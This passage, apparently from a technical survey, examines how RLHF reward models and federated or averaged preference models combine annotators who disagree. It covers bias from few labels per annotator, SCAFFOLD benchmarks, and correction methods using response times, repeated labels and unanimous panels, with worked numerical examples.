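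The difference in reward between two responses, D(θ), is now a curved function of the parameters. Switching a label from A to B still adds D(θ) to the loss, but this now changes the loss's curvature as well as its gradient. Both changes depend on how often an annotator chooses B. Annotators who disagree with the pool therefore differ from it in both curvature and gradient, so b_h is generally not zero even if everyone judges the same pairs.

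For example, let D(θ) = θ + θ³ and keep the 70/30 pool. The larger group's models fit D = 1, which gives θ = 0.682, and the smaller group's fit D = −3, which gives θ = −1.213. The average parameter is 0.114, which gives a reward difference of +0.115. One-shot averaging now favours A slightly more than the pooled fit does, although the annotators and their choices have not changed.

A developer could avoid this by freezing the network and training only a final linear layer, which makes the reward linear in the trained parameters. Averaging the models' predicted rewards instead of their parameters would also work, but the developer would have to keep every annotator's model or train a new one on the averaged predictions. Either way, each annotator would have to provide enough labels to fit a separate model.

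### Too few labels per annotator

Suppose each annotator in the 70/30 pool judges the same pair ten times. The natural estimate of an annotator's utility difference is the log-odds, log(k/(10 − k)), where k is the number of times that annotator chose A. The estimate is infinite if all ten choices are the same, which happens for 62% of the smaller group and about 4% of the larger one.

A single infinite estimate makes the average infinite or undefined, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Even if each annotator provides 100 labels, a pool of 100 annotators has about a 21% chance of including someone in the smaller group who never chose A. With 1,000 annotators, the chance is 90%.

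In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games from the start of an NBA season. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so their estimated strength was minus infinity. Standard software instead reported −19.24, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. If a developer fitted each annotator's model this way and averaged the results, one such meaningless number could outweigh many sensible estimates.

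When a reward model has many features, an annotator's estimate can be infinite even if their choices are less consistent. This happens whenever some set of weights correctly predicts all of that person's choices, which is nearly always possible if they have labelled fewer pairs than there are features. In Aouad and colleagues' simulation, each persona supplied about 1,000 labels, but the utility vectors had 2,880 components. The pooled data were sufficient for a single fit, but most of the 200 separate fits would have had no finite solution. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, prove that in large problems with normally distributed features, a finite estimate almost always exists below a threshold ratio of features to labels and almost never exists above it.

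A penalty can keep the estimates finite. For a single pair, the penalty Kosmidis and Firth analyse amounts to adding half a choice to each side before taking the log-odds. It also pulls estimates towards indifference. The table shows the resulting average estimates in the 70/30 pool.

| Labels per annotator | Larger group (true value 1) | Smaller group (true value −3) | Whole pool (true value −0.20) |
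|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | −0.99 | +0.057 |
| 5 | 0.96 | −2.10 | +0.040 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −2.53 | −0.058 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −2.83 | −0.148 |

More annotators bring the result closer to the figure in the last column, not to −0.20. With five labels each, a million annotators would produce a model that reliably favours A. The error mostly comes from the smaller group, because it takes many judgments of the same pair to distinguish someone who chooses A 5% of the time from someone who never does. When labels are scarce, separate training therefore underestimates strong preferences, as the pooled fit does. With one label each, the result depends only on the pool's overall choice rate, so separate training adds no information.

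### Error terms for one-shot averaging

This bias does not require any disagreement between annotators. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012) studied one-shot averaging in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*. They divided one dataset at random among many machines, so that all the machines had the same kind of data. With N machines and n examples on each, they prove that the mean squared error is at most of order

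1/(nN) + 1/n².

The first term is the error of a single fit to all the data. The second comes largely from the bias of each machine's estimate and does not depend on N, the number of machines. Ignoring constants, the terms are 0.00001 and 0.000001 for 100 machines with 1,000 examples each, so averaging adds little error. With 10,000 machines and ten examples each, the total amount of data is the same, but the second term rises to 0.01 and dominates. Once N is larger than n, the number of examples per machine, adding machines does little to improve the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the parameters lie in a bounded range, which rules out infinite estimates.

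In *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, Rosenblatt and Nadler (2014) calculated the bias. Its leading term is δ/n for the average and δ/(nN) for a single fit to all the data, where δ depends on the loss and the data. Averaging is therefore N times more biased, but the two methods are almost equally accurate when n is large compared with the number of parameters. In their simulations, linear models lost little accuracy from averaging, while non-linear models could lose a lot.

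One-shot averaging can also fail to help. *Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method* (Shamir, Srebro and Zhang, 2013) gives a one-parameter problem with a weakly curved loss, where averaging the estimates from any number of machines is no better, up to a constant factor, than using the estimate from one machine. Weak curvature is common in practice because developers often rely on a small regularization penalty for curvature and reduce that penalty as the dataset grows.

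### Correcting the bias of short label records

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a correction. Each machine fits its model twice, once to all its data and once to a random fraction of them. Bias is larger with less data, so the difference between the two fits gives an estimate of it. If the fraction is one half, the corrected estimate is

2 × (average of full fits) − (average of half fits),

which has the same form as the extrapolation from two step sizes described earlier. The second error term falls from 1/n² to 1/n³. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 240 million records of search advertisements, with about 740,000 features, and found a substantial improvement over plain averaging.

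In the 70/30 pool with ten labels each, the same correction gives 2 × (−0.058) − 0.040 = −0.157, which reduces the error from 0.14 to 0.04. The remaining error still does not depend on the number of annotators, and the correction makes individual estimates noisier.

No correction can remove the bias for every annotator if the number of labels is fixed. If an annotator chooses A with probability p and labels the pair n times, the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so it cannot equal the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), for every p.

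The bias can be removed if the number of labels is allowed to vary. Mendo (2024) describes such a method in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*. Applied to preferences, it would ask an annotator to judge the pair repeatedly until the person had chosen A a set number of times, r, and then start again and continue until the person had chosen B r times. If these two stages take N₁ and N₂ labels, the estimate is

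1/N₁ + 1/(N₁ + 1) + … + 1/(N₂ − 1)

when N₂ is larger than N₁, with the roles exchanged and the sign reversed when it is smaller. For example, with r = 2, someone who needs three labels to choose A twice and then eight to choose B twice gets an estimate of 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/7 = 1.09. The estimate is always finite, and its expected value is exactly the log-odds.

With this method, adding annotators does solve the problem. An average over 7,000 people from the larger group and 3,000 from the smaller one would typically be within about 0.01 of −0.20. But each annotator must give r/(p(1 − p)) labels on average, which for r = 2 is about ten in the larger group and 44 in the smaller one, so this one pair would take about 204,000 labels in total. An annotator with a utility difference of 10 would need about 44,000. The method also requires each annotator's answers to be independent, but people who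 see the same pair again are likely to remember what they chose.

In *Order Optimal One-Shot Distributed Learning*, Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Golestani (2019) avoid averaging the fitted models. Each machine instead sends one short message for the server to combine with the others. The error tends to zero as the number of machines, N, grows, even if each machine has only a few examples. However, for a model with d ≥ 2 parameters, the guaranteed error falls only as N^(−1/d). With 20 parameters, halving that error would take about a million times as many machines. The result also assumes that all the machines' data come from the same distribution, so it does not show how to average the utilities of people who disagree.

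### Annotators who label more

In ordinary RLHF every label counts once, so an annotator who labels three times as many pairs has three times the influence on the loss. Training each annotator's model separately can exaggerate this. If a model with more examples takes more local steps and also gets more weight in the server's average, its annotator's influence can grow with the square of the number of examples.

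Suppose each annotator in the smaller group of the 70/30 pool supplies three times as many labels as each annotator in the larger group. Training on the combined labels would give a reward difference of −0.63, because the smaller group now provides 56% of the labels. Federated averaging with small steps would give −1.46, because each annotator in the smaller group would count nine times as much as one in the larger group. Both results favour B, but they overstate its advantage in average utility, which is 0.20.

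FedNova, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, would bring the result back to −0.63. The developer would also have to stop weighting by the number of labels to give each person equal weight, which would return the result to +0.104. Recruiting more annotators with the same labelling habits would change none of these results.

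## Experiments that average preference models across clients

Since 2024, several teams have trained preference models on separate clients' data and averaged them, usually to keep people's choices private. These models are neural networks, so averaging could in theory shift them even if everyone judged the same pairs. None of the experiments below measured how far the averaged model was from the pooled optimum, but some of their results are relevant. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), a survey with a literature search up to 29 September 2026, cites only three methods that federate preference or reward models for language models.

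### A shared selector for 53 annotators

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes itself as the first work to collect preferences for RLHF through federated learning. Its method, FedBis, trains a selector, a language model that picks between two responses to a prompt. In the main experiment, the responses were summaries of Reddit posts, and each of 53 clients held the labels of one real annotator. In each of 500 rounds, the server sampled five clients, each client trained the selector for 30 steps on its own labels, and the server took a weighted average of their models. The finished selector labelled new pairs of responses, and a second language model was trained on those labels with DPO.

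Wu and colleagues expected that disagreement between clients would pull the average away from the global optimum and slow training, so they built a second version, FedBiscuit. It sorts clients into three or five equal-sized clusters by which selector best predicts their labels, trains one selector per cluster, and combines the selectors' choices by vote.

Clustering helped less than expected. The team tried three selectors (Qwen-2 0.5B, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B) with two language models, and an automatic judge compared the resulting summaries with human ones. A single selector did better than clustered ones in four of the six combinations. With Qwen-2 0.5B as the selector and Gemma-2B as the language model, the single selector's summaries won 86.7% of comparisons, against 78.5% for three clusters and 74.0% for five. Wu and colleagues suggest that these annotators disagreed little because they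 met from time to time to reach a consensus.

In a question-answering task with 200 clients, the better of the two clustered versions did better in five of six comparisons, but by at most about half a percentage point. Each client was a dataset with a different mixture of Reddit topics, not a person, and the labels recorded which answer had more likes. The clusters therefore grouped clients by topic rather than by personal preference.

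Neither experiment included a selector trained on the pooled labels, so they cannot show whether separate training changed the result. Wu and colleagues compared FedBis with federated DPO, which won only 49.0% of comparisons with Gemma-2B, but they attribute the gap between the two methods mainly to the data. Federated DPO trained on other models' responses, while FedBis labelled responses from the model it was improving.

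### Federated training against pooled training

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) included a pooled baseline in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*. They wanted a shared reward model that each client could then adapt to its own labels. In their synthetic dataset, 40 clients judged pairs of responses that differed either in level (elementary or PhD) or in humour. The clients formed four groups, one for each combination of tastes. Each group had ten clients in the even pool. In the uneven pool, the two groups that preferred elementary answers had 15 clients each and the other two had five each.

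The model was Qwen2-0.5B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. In each round, five clients trained for 30 local steps each. The table gives the results after 200 rounds. The last column is the average difference in reward on held-out pairs that the shared model got wrong.

| Pool | Training | Accuracy of shared model | After ten steps on each client's own labels | Reward difference on wrong pairs |
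|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Pooled | 50.45% | 52.15% | 15.77 |
| Even | Federated | 50.40% | 93.45% | 2.34 |
| Uneven | Pooled | 59.85% | 60.50% | 19.42 |
| Uneven | Federated | 61.80% | 61.75% | 27.02 |
| Uneven | Federated, groups sampled almost equally | 54.95% | 92.35% | 3.65 |

In the even pool, half the clients prefer each response in every pair, so the best single model gives both responses the same reward. Any shared model scores about 50% on this pool, so accuracy doesn't measure how far a model is from the pooled optimum. A model that gave equal rewards would have an average loss of 0.69 on held-out pairs. The average reward differences imply that the federated model's loss was at most about 1.9, while the pooled model's was at least 7.8.

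In this experiment, federated averaging came closer to the pooled optimum than pooled training did. A likely reason is that pooled training overfitted. Each pair had a label from only one client, and a network can memorise such labels and become very confident about them. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that averaging preserves what the clients' models have in common, the ability to detect the style of a response, while their opposite preferences cancel. This leaves the shared model with almost no preference, and a few local steps are enough to move it either way.

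In the uneven pool, 75% of clients preferred elementary answers, so the best reward difference was log 3, or about 1.1, for level and still zero for humour. The federated model far overshot both. Pooled training overshot too, so local steps cannot be the whole explanation. The federated model was also still changing after 200 rounds. With ten local steps, it reached 90.55% accuracy after 400 rounds.

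Sampling the groups almost equally fixed the slow adaptation by changing the training objective. Each round used one client from every group and a fifth client chosen at random, which cut the expected share of clients who preferred elementary answers from 75% to 55%. Kim and colleagues' full method, FedGD, identifies the groups during training and weights them equally, so it approaches the optimum of a different loss from the one that weights every client equally.

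The team also used 34 real annotators from the Reddit summarisation data, who had supplied 144,502 comparisons. Before any adaptation to individuals, the federated model predicted their choices better than the pooled model with all three base networks:

| Base model | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 58.06% | 60.82% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 63.71% | 67.88% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.65% | 71.29% |

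The pooled model's failure to win is only weak evidence that drift did no serious damage here. Thirty steps of 16 comparisons each cover only about a tenth of an average annotator's labels, so the clients never trained close to completion. The pooled models may also have overfitted again. FedGD's advantage over plain federated averaging is less certain. After 240 local steps with the smallest model, it scored 64.41% against 63.00%, but this was a single run with 1,700 test comparisons, where sampling error alone is about 1.2 points.

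A sharper test would vary the number of local steps. *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026), the dissertation behind this work, compares 1, 5, 15 and 30 steps with pooled training, using equal computation. However, it again measures accuracy before and after personalisation, which does not show how far the shared model is from the pooled optimum.

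### Gradient diversity is not displacement

Jiang and Sarkar (2026) measured disagreement directly in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*. Each of five clients held a different mixture of 120 comparisons from SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers ranked by readers' votes. The model was DistilGPT-2 (about 82 million parameters). In each of 80 rounds, each client took three local steps, and the server averaged the full model. In the personalised version, each client also kept a small adapter that it never sent to the server.

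The quantity they tracked is gradient diversity,

κ² = (1/N) Σ ‖∇f(θ) − ∇f_c(θ)‖²,

the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the pooled gradient. During personalised training it fell from about 1,500 to 350 within ten rounds, and then to between 150 and 200. Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge that part of this fall reflects general progress in training, because gradients tend to shrink as a model improves. They plotted κ² only for the version with adapters, so the curve cannot show how much of the fall the adapters caused.

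κ² also does not measure how far the averaged model is from the pooled optimum. In the earlier example with equal curvatures and optima at 0 and 10, the clients' gradients at the pooled optimum are 5 and −5, so κ² = 25, yet federated averaging settles exactly at that optimum. In the example with curvatures 1 and 3 and optima at 0 and 4, the gradients are 3 and −3, so κ² is only 9, but with ten local steps of size 0.1 the model settles 0.61 away from the pooled optimum. SCAFFOLD removes that displacement without changing κ² at the optimum.

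Jiang and Sarkar's bound contains an error floor proportional to the number of local steps and to κ². They attribute the floor to κ² and say that no algorithmic choice within ordinary federated DPO can remove it. With one local step and every client taking part, there is no heterogeneity bias, but the term remains in the bound, so in that case the floor is a property of the bound rather than of the method.

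Pooled training again did worst in their comparison, with about 75% accuracy against roughly 80% for the personalised version. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the pooled run used four comparisons per step and the federated runs used 20 in total. They also measured accuracy on the clients' own training pairs.

### Conflicting gradients and client drift

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, consider clients who rank the same two responses in opposite orders. The clients' gradients may point in opposite directions, and federated averaging then gives a model that "satisfies no client well". They identify this conflict as client drift.

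A case with two annotators shows why client drift should be distinguished from the bias caused by averaging preferences. Suppose one annotator chooses response A 90% of the time and the other 10%, and their shared model starts with equal rewards. Their gradients are opposite, so with a step size of 1, ten local steps take their models to reward differences of +1.70 and −1.70. The local models drift, but their average stays at 0, the pooled optimum, for any number of local steps. The averaged model matches neither annotator's preferences, but pooled training would produce the same model, and control variates would not change it.

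Whenever clients disagree, their gradients oppose one another at the pooled optimum, because they average to zero there. To leading order, these gradients shift the averaged model away from that optimum only if they are correlated with curvature. This may well happen in a neural network, but showing it would require comparing the averaged model with the pooled optimum.

Jiang and colleagues instead measured the average distance between the clients' models and their mean. In the example above, that distance is 1.70, while the displacement is zero. They used a small GPT-2 network without pretraining, 120 comparisons in total, and five clients. Three clients held mostly dialogue comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and the other two held mostly SHP data. Each client took eight local steps per round for 50 rounds.

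Greater spread did not mean a worse fit. Ordinary federated DPO had a spread of roughly 0.10 to 0.12 and a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, no better than treating all responses as equally good. A version without a server, in which clients mixed their models only with their neighbours' models, had a higher spread of about 0.13 but a lower loss of 0.55. Pooled training had a loss of 0.42.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary federated DPO to another problem, which they call reference drift. DPO measures rewards relative to a starting model, so clients with different starting models optimise different rewards. Giving all clients a new common reference every four rounds lowered the loss to 0.62, with a similar spread between clients. The paper presents these results only as a proof of concept.

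### SCAFFOLD on preference data

At least two benchmarks have applied SCAFFOLD to preference data, both with DPO. *OpenFedLLM* (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter model and five clients over 100 rounds. Two clients took part in each round, with ten local steps. The datasets were UltraFeedback, which contains scored responses to general instructions, and HH-RLHF.

| Training data | Test | Federated averaging | SCAFFOLD |
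|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Knowledge (MMLU) | 37.14 | 38.58 |
| UltraFeedback | Conversation (MT-Bench) | 4.52 | 4.16 |
| HH-RLHF | Refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench) | 39.04 | 44.81 |
| HH-RLHF | Conversation (MT-Bench) | 4.20 | 4.22 |

The results are mixed. This is expected because the UltraFeedback clients held random shares of the same data, which left little systematic drift for SCAFFOLD to correct.

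*FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024) provided a more realistic test with 747 real users of a website that lets people compare chatbots. Each user had contributed at least five comparisons, with an average of 13. Most users preferred longer responses, but to different degrees. SCAFFOLD's average score was 5.77, against 5.75 for federated averaging.

Drift may have occurred despite this near tie. With a standard setting of ten local steps of eight comparisons each, training would use an average user's data about six times per round, easily enough for local models to drift. But only a small proportion of users took part in each of the 100 or 200 rounds, so many probably returned rarely or never. In that case, SCAFFOLD behaves much like federated averaging. Both benchmarks also scored the final language model on general tests, which poorly measure how well it fits the pooled preferences.

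SCAFFOLD's results on other data are just as uneven. In *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026), where clients took part in about one round in ten, an untuned version collapsed in all five runs on CIFAR-10 photographs and in four of five on handwritten characters, but it was the most accurate method tested on text from Shakespeare. A useful experiment on preferences would bring the same annotators back repeatedly, give them systematically different prompts, and compare SCAFFOLD's predictions with those of a well-regularised pooled model.

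### Averaging finished models

Some researchers average preference-trained models only once, after training. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), Ramé, Couairon and colleagues trained several copies of one model, each on a different reward, and then took weighted averages of their parameters. A user can choose the weights afterwards without further training. The averaged models performed nearly as well as models trained directly on the corresponding mixture of rewards. In *Personalized Soups* (2023), Jang, Kim and colleagues trained a separate policy for each individual preference, such as for elementary or expert-level answers, and then merged the policies.

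This is one-shot averaging, but each "client" is an objective rather than a person. There are only a few objectives, each with enough data to train its own model, so short label records are not a problem. The common starting point also matters because, if fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little, the network's output is almost linear in them over that range, and averaging parameters is nearly the same as averaging outputs. Annotators' models might not combine as well if they had moved further apart.

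In *WARM* (2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues averaged reward models rather than policies, and found that the average was more robust to inconsistent labels. They trained all the models on the same preference data with different settings. Averaging reduced the errors of individual training runs, which is a different task from combining the preferences of people who disagree. The federated methods above are closer to combining such preferences, but they average after every round instead of once.

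### More clients, with fewer labels each

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of clients. HH-RLHF was split so that half the clients had only helpfulness comparisons and the other half only harmlessness comparisons. The paper's method, FedVPA-GP, takes a simple average of the clients' shared parameters and gives each client a short vector that adjusts the model's choices. GPT-4o judged the final models' responses against those of a fixed baseline. With Gemma-2B, the win rates were as follows.

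| Clients | Federated DPO: helpful | Federated DPO: harmless | FedVPA-GP: helpful | FedVPA-GP: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.3% | 83.1% | 73.2% | 96.3% |
| 50 | 44.2% | 78.5% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 41.2% | 75.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

Every method got worse as clients were added. However, more clients shared the same dataset, so each had fewer labels, and the share of clients taking part in each round fell from half to a tenth. The result therefore does not show that extra annotators do harm. With pooled training, dividing the same labels among more owners would make no difference.

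Changing the mixture of clients had a clearer effect. With ten clients and Qwen-2 0.5B, FedBiscuit's helpfulness win rate was 51.2% when 80% of the clients held helpfulness data and 44.2% when 20% did. Its harmlessness win rate was 70.2% with the first mixture and 78.2% with the second.

Jiang and Sarkar kept 120 comparisons per client but varied how many of the same five clients took part in each round. Gradients stayed large with one client per round and were smaller with three or five. This is the expected reduction in sampling noise, but the heterogeneity term in their bound does not depend on the number of participating clients.

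None of these experiments increased the number of clients while keeping the number of labels per client fixed. Data for such a test already exist in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026), which divides 6,550 comparisons among 131 clients, 50 each. One could train on random subsets of 30 and 60 clients and on all 131, then compare each result with a pooled fit to the same clients' data to see whether the gap between them shrinks as the number of clients grows.

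## Methods that recover more than the pooled optimum

Federated averaging and SCAFFOLD can at best bring a shared reward model to the pooled optimum. Anonymous labels are not enough to rank responses by average utility, because two populations can give identical labels even when they differ in which response has the higher average utility. A developer can make an assumption about how people differ, collect more information about them, or give up on average utility and combine the labels by a different rule.

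### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

Aouad and colleagues assume that people's deviations from the average utility are symmetric. For every person who favours response A over B by some amount more than average, another favours it by the same amount less than average. Normal distributions, which economists often use to describe differences in taste, satisfy this condition.

Under this assumption, the majority chooses the response with the higher average utility in every pair. If A and B have the same average utility, then for every person with a utility difference of e there is another with −e. Since σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1, these two people together choose A half the time, and so does the whole pool. If A's average utility then rises while the deviations stay the same, everyone becomes more likely to choose A, so the pool chooses A more than half the time. The same argument applies to B.

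Standard fitting can still fail in a symmetric population, because one reward model has to fit many pairs at once and the logistic loss penalizes any mismatch with the choice rate on each pair. The sign estimator uses only the direction of each choice and selects the reward model that misranks the fewest recorded choices.

In an earlier example, half of the annotators had the utility vector (2, −1) and half had (0, 1), and the pooled fit pointed 13 degrees away from their average, (1, 0). This population is symmetric. If two responses differ by x₁ in the first feature and x₂ in the second, the two groups' utility differences are 2x₁ − x₂ and x₂. The pool prefers the first response exactly when x₁ is positive, so with enough data the sign estimator finds (1, 0).

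In a symmetric population, the remaining error is sampling error, which more annotators reduce. Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and true average utility vectors shrinks as n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the total number of comparisons across all annotators. Halving the angle therefore takes about eight times as many comparisons. Earlier methods for equally general populations had rates closer to n^(−1/d) for d features, so with ten features, halving the angle would take about a thousand times as many comparisons.

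The number of wrongly ranked choices is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps and gives no gradient. Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth S-shaped curve that becomes steeper during training. They can't use the logistic loss, the usual smooth substitute, because it would produce the standard fit again.

In the persona simulation described earlier, the sign estimator cut the angular error from 63 to 41 degrees and the share of misranked pairs from about 12% to 8%. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method evidently tolerates some asymmetry. More comparisons would reduce the part of the remaining error due to sampling, but not the part due to asymmetry. In a later version of the paper, Aouad and colleagues report that the method also predicted preferences in real human feedback better than standard fitting did. Such datasets record choices rather than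 utilities, so this result does not test whether the method's ranking follows average utility.

The sign estimator fails in the 70/30 example. The average utility difference is −0.20, and deviations from it are far from symmetric, at +1.2 in the larger group and −2.8 in the smaller one. Since the pool chooses A 52.6% of the time, the sign estimator picks A, and adding annotators makes it more certain to do so. The error can't be detected from the labels, because they could equally come from a symmetric population in which everyone has a difference of +0.104.

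*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that preferences vary in strength. Its version of DPO multiplies the reward difference by a random strength and learns the distribution of strengths from the labels. The paper reports a gain of 11.2 points in aggregate performance with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Because every strength is positive, however, the method can represent people who prefer A strongly or weakly but not people who prefer B. It would also favour A in the 70/30 example.

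### Detecting disagreement from anonymous labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which is better suited to finding disagreement than to resolving it. The method gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single reward. In one version, the model learns the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each response. A response that some people love and others hate should get a large variance.

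The r² of such a model is the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' means. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured it on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The combined model had no information about which instruction each annotator had followed, so the drop shows that the method can detect a hidden difference.

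A developer can also use the distributions to be cautious, by ranking answers on the low end of their utility distributions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. A distributional model that ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

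The variance includes the effect of any hidden influence on the labels, so it mixes disagreement between people with inconsistency within one person. Adding annotators makes the estimated variances more precise, but it does not turn the estimated means into average utilities.

### Recording how long people take to choose

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover the average utility difference from anonymous annotators who each make one choice.

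They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. Evidence builds up as a random path that drifts towards the preferred response at a speed v, equal to the difference in the person's utility between the two responses. The person chooses A if the path reaches b first, and B if it reaches −b first. If we ignore response times, this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the person chooses A with probability σ(2bv).

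With b = ½, the choice rates are the same as before. In the 70/30 pool, people who choose B would take about 20% less time on average than people who choose A, because most people who choose B belong to the group with the stronger preference. In the population where everyone has a difference of +0.104, both choices would take equally long. The times therefore distinguish two populations that have identical labels.

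Echenique and colleagues score each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B and multiply the score by a weight that depends on the response time. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting makes the expected result equal to the person's utility difference, whatever that difference is. The average over many people then converges to the average utility difference, which is −0.20 in the 70/30 pool. In practice b is unknown, so they estimate it from the response times using a version of the Richardson extrapolation described earlier.

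They tested the method on 98 people who had chosen between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of separate fits to each person's choices. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate pointed about 4 degrees away from the target, while the standard fit levelled off between 6 and 7 degrees.

The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary b, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. Otherwise a hasty person could look like someone with strong preferences. In RLHF, much of the recorded time would also be spent reading two long answers. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time spent on anything other than deciding. They note that standard preference datasets do not record response times, but that recording them would take little effort.

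### Linking several labels to one person

Shirali and colleagues use two labels from each person to correct DPO. If d_c is person c's utility difference, d̄ is the average of these differences and V is their variance, then the pool's rate of choosing A is

average of σ(d_c) ≈ σ(d̄) + ½σ″(d̄)·V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. DPO and standard reward models use only the first term. Adding the second, which Shirali and colleagues call the first-order correction, requires an estimate of V. They prove that no method that works by minimising an average loss can consistently estimate V from anonymous labels.

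V can be estimated from two labels per person on the same pair. If person c chooses A with probability p_c, the chance that a randomly chosen person chooses A twice is the average of p_c². The chance that two different people both choose A is the square of the average of p_c. The difference is the variance of p_c, and dividing it by the squared slope of σ at d̄ gives an estimate of V. In the 70/30 pool, a person who judged the same pair twice would give the same answer about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone had a difference of +0.104.

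Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how one person will judge any two pairs, and then use the same pair for both inputs. This way, nobody has to judge the same pair twice, when they might remember their first answer.

The correction works well when disagreement is moderate and balanced. Suppose half of the annotators have a utility difference of +1.5 and the other half −0.5, so the average is 0.50. A pooled fit gives 0.40, and the corrected fit gives 0.50. In the 70/30 example, however, the correction moves the estimate from +0.10 to +0.17, further from the average of −0.20. The variance V measures how widely opinions are spread but not which side the extreme ones are on. Adding annotators makes the estimate of V more precise but doesn't supply this missing information.

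Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with three equally common types of user. DPO favoured a compromise between the three types, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Strengthening the correction beyond its theoretical value brought the policy even closer to the best one.

Collecting more labels from each person tells a developer more about how people disagree. With k labels from each person on one pair, a developer can learn the averages of p_c, p_c², and so on up to p_c^k, but nothing else about how p_c varies. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* derives how large k must be to rank responses correctly when their average utilities differ by at least Δ. If a developer fits each person's utilities within their allowed range and averages the results, halving Δ can require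 four times as many labels per person. Better methods need only a fixed number of extra labels per person each time Δ halves, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

One of the better methods replaces a person's estimated log-odds with

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − w)),

where w is the number of times the person chose A, and a bracket counts as zero if it has no terms. The estimate is always finite. Averaged over an unlimited number of people in the 70/30 pool, it gives the following results.

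| Labels per person | Average estimate (true value −0.20) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.052 |
| 2 | +0.078 |
| 5 | +0.047 |
| 8 | −0.010 |
| 10 | −0.042 |
| 20 | −0.134 |
| 50 | −0.192 |

The error eventually falls exponentially with the number of labels per person, but it falls slowly when people choose as consistently as the smaller group does. Adding annotators does not reduce it. The paper also gives a method that varies the number of labels at random, so that most people answer once or twice and a few answer many times. In one set of simulations, this method used an average of between 1 and 2.24 labels per person. Even that may be hard to arrange. According to the paper, Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

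### Labels from every type of annotator

Suppose a developer knows there are K equally common types of annotator and can get a label from each type on every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a loss function can then train a policy directly, as DPO does, and still consistently estimate the policy with the highest average utility (after the usual penalty). The loss uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

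This works because the types choose independently, so the odds that all K types choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of their individual odds. Each type's log-odds equal its utility difference between A and B. The log of the product is therefore the sum of the K utility differences, and dividing by K gives the average.

A panel of ten annotators that matches the 70/30 pool has seven from the larger group and three from the smaller one. Their utility differences add up to 7 − 9 = −2, so unanimous panels choose A 12% of the time. Dividing the log-odds of −2 by ten gives exactly −0.20, the average utility difference. More panels bring the estimate closer to this average, but only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous, so each usable comparison would require around 100,000 labels.

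Shirali and colleagues consider losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give them. They prove that if there are more than three types, every consistent loss of this kind must ignore all disagreements, which means discarding the other panels. A developer who trains the policy directly therefore has to choose between a consistent method and one that uses the data efficiently.

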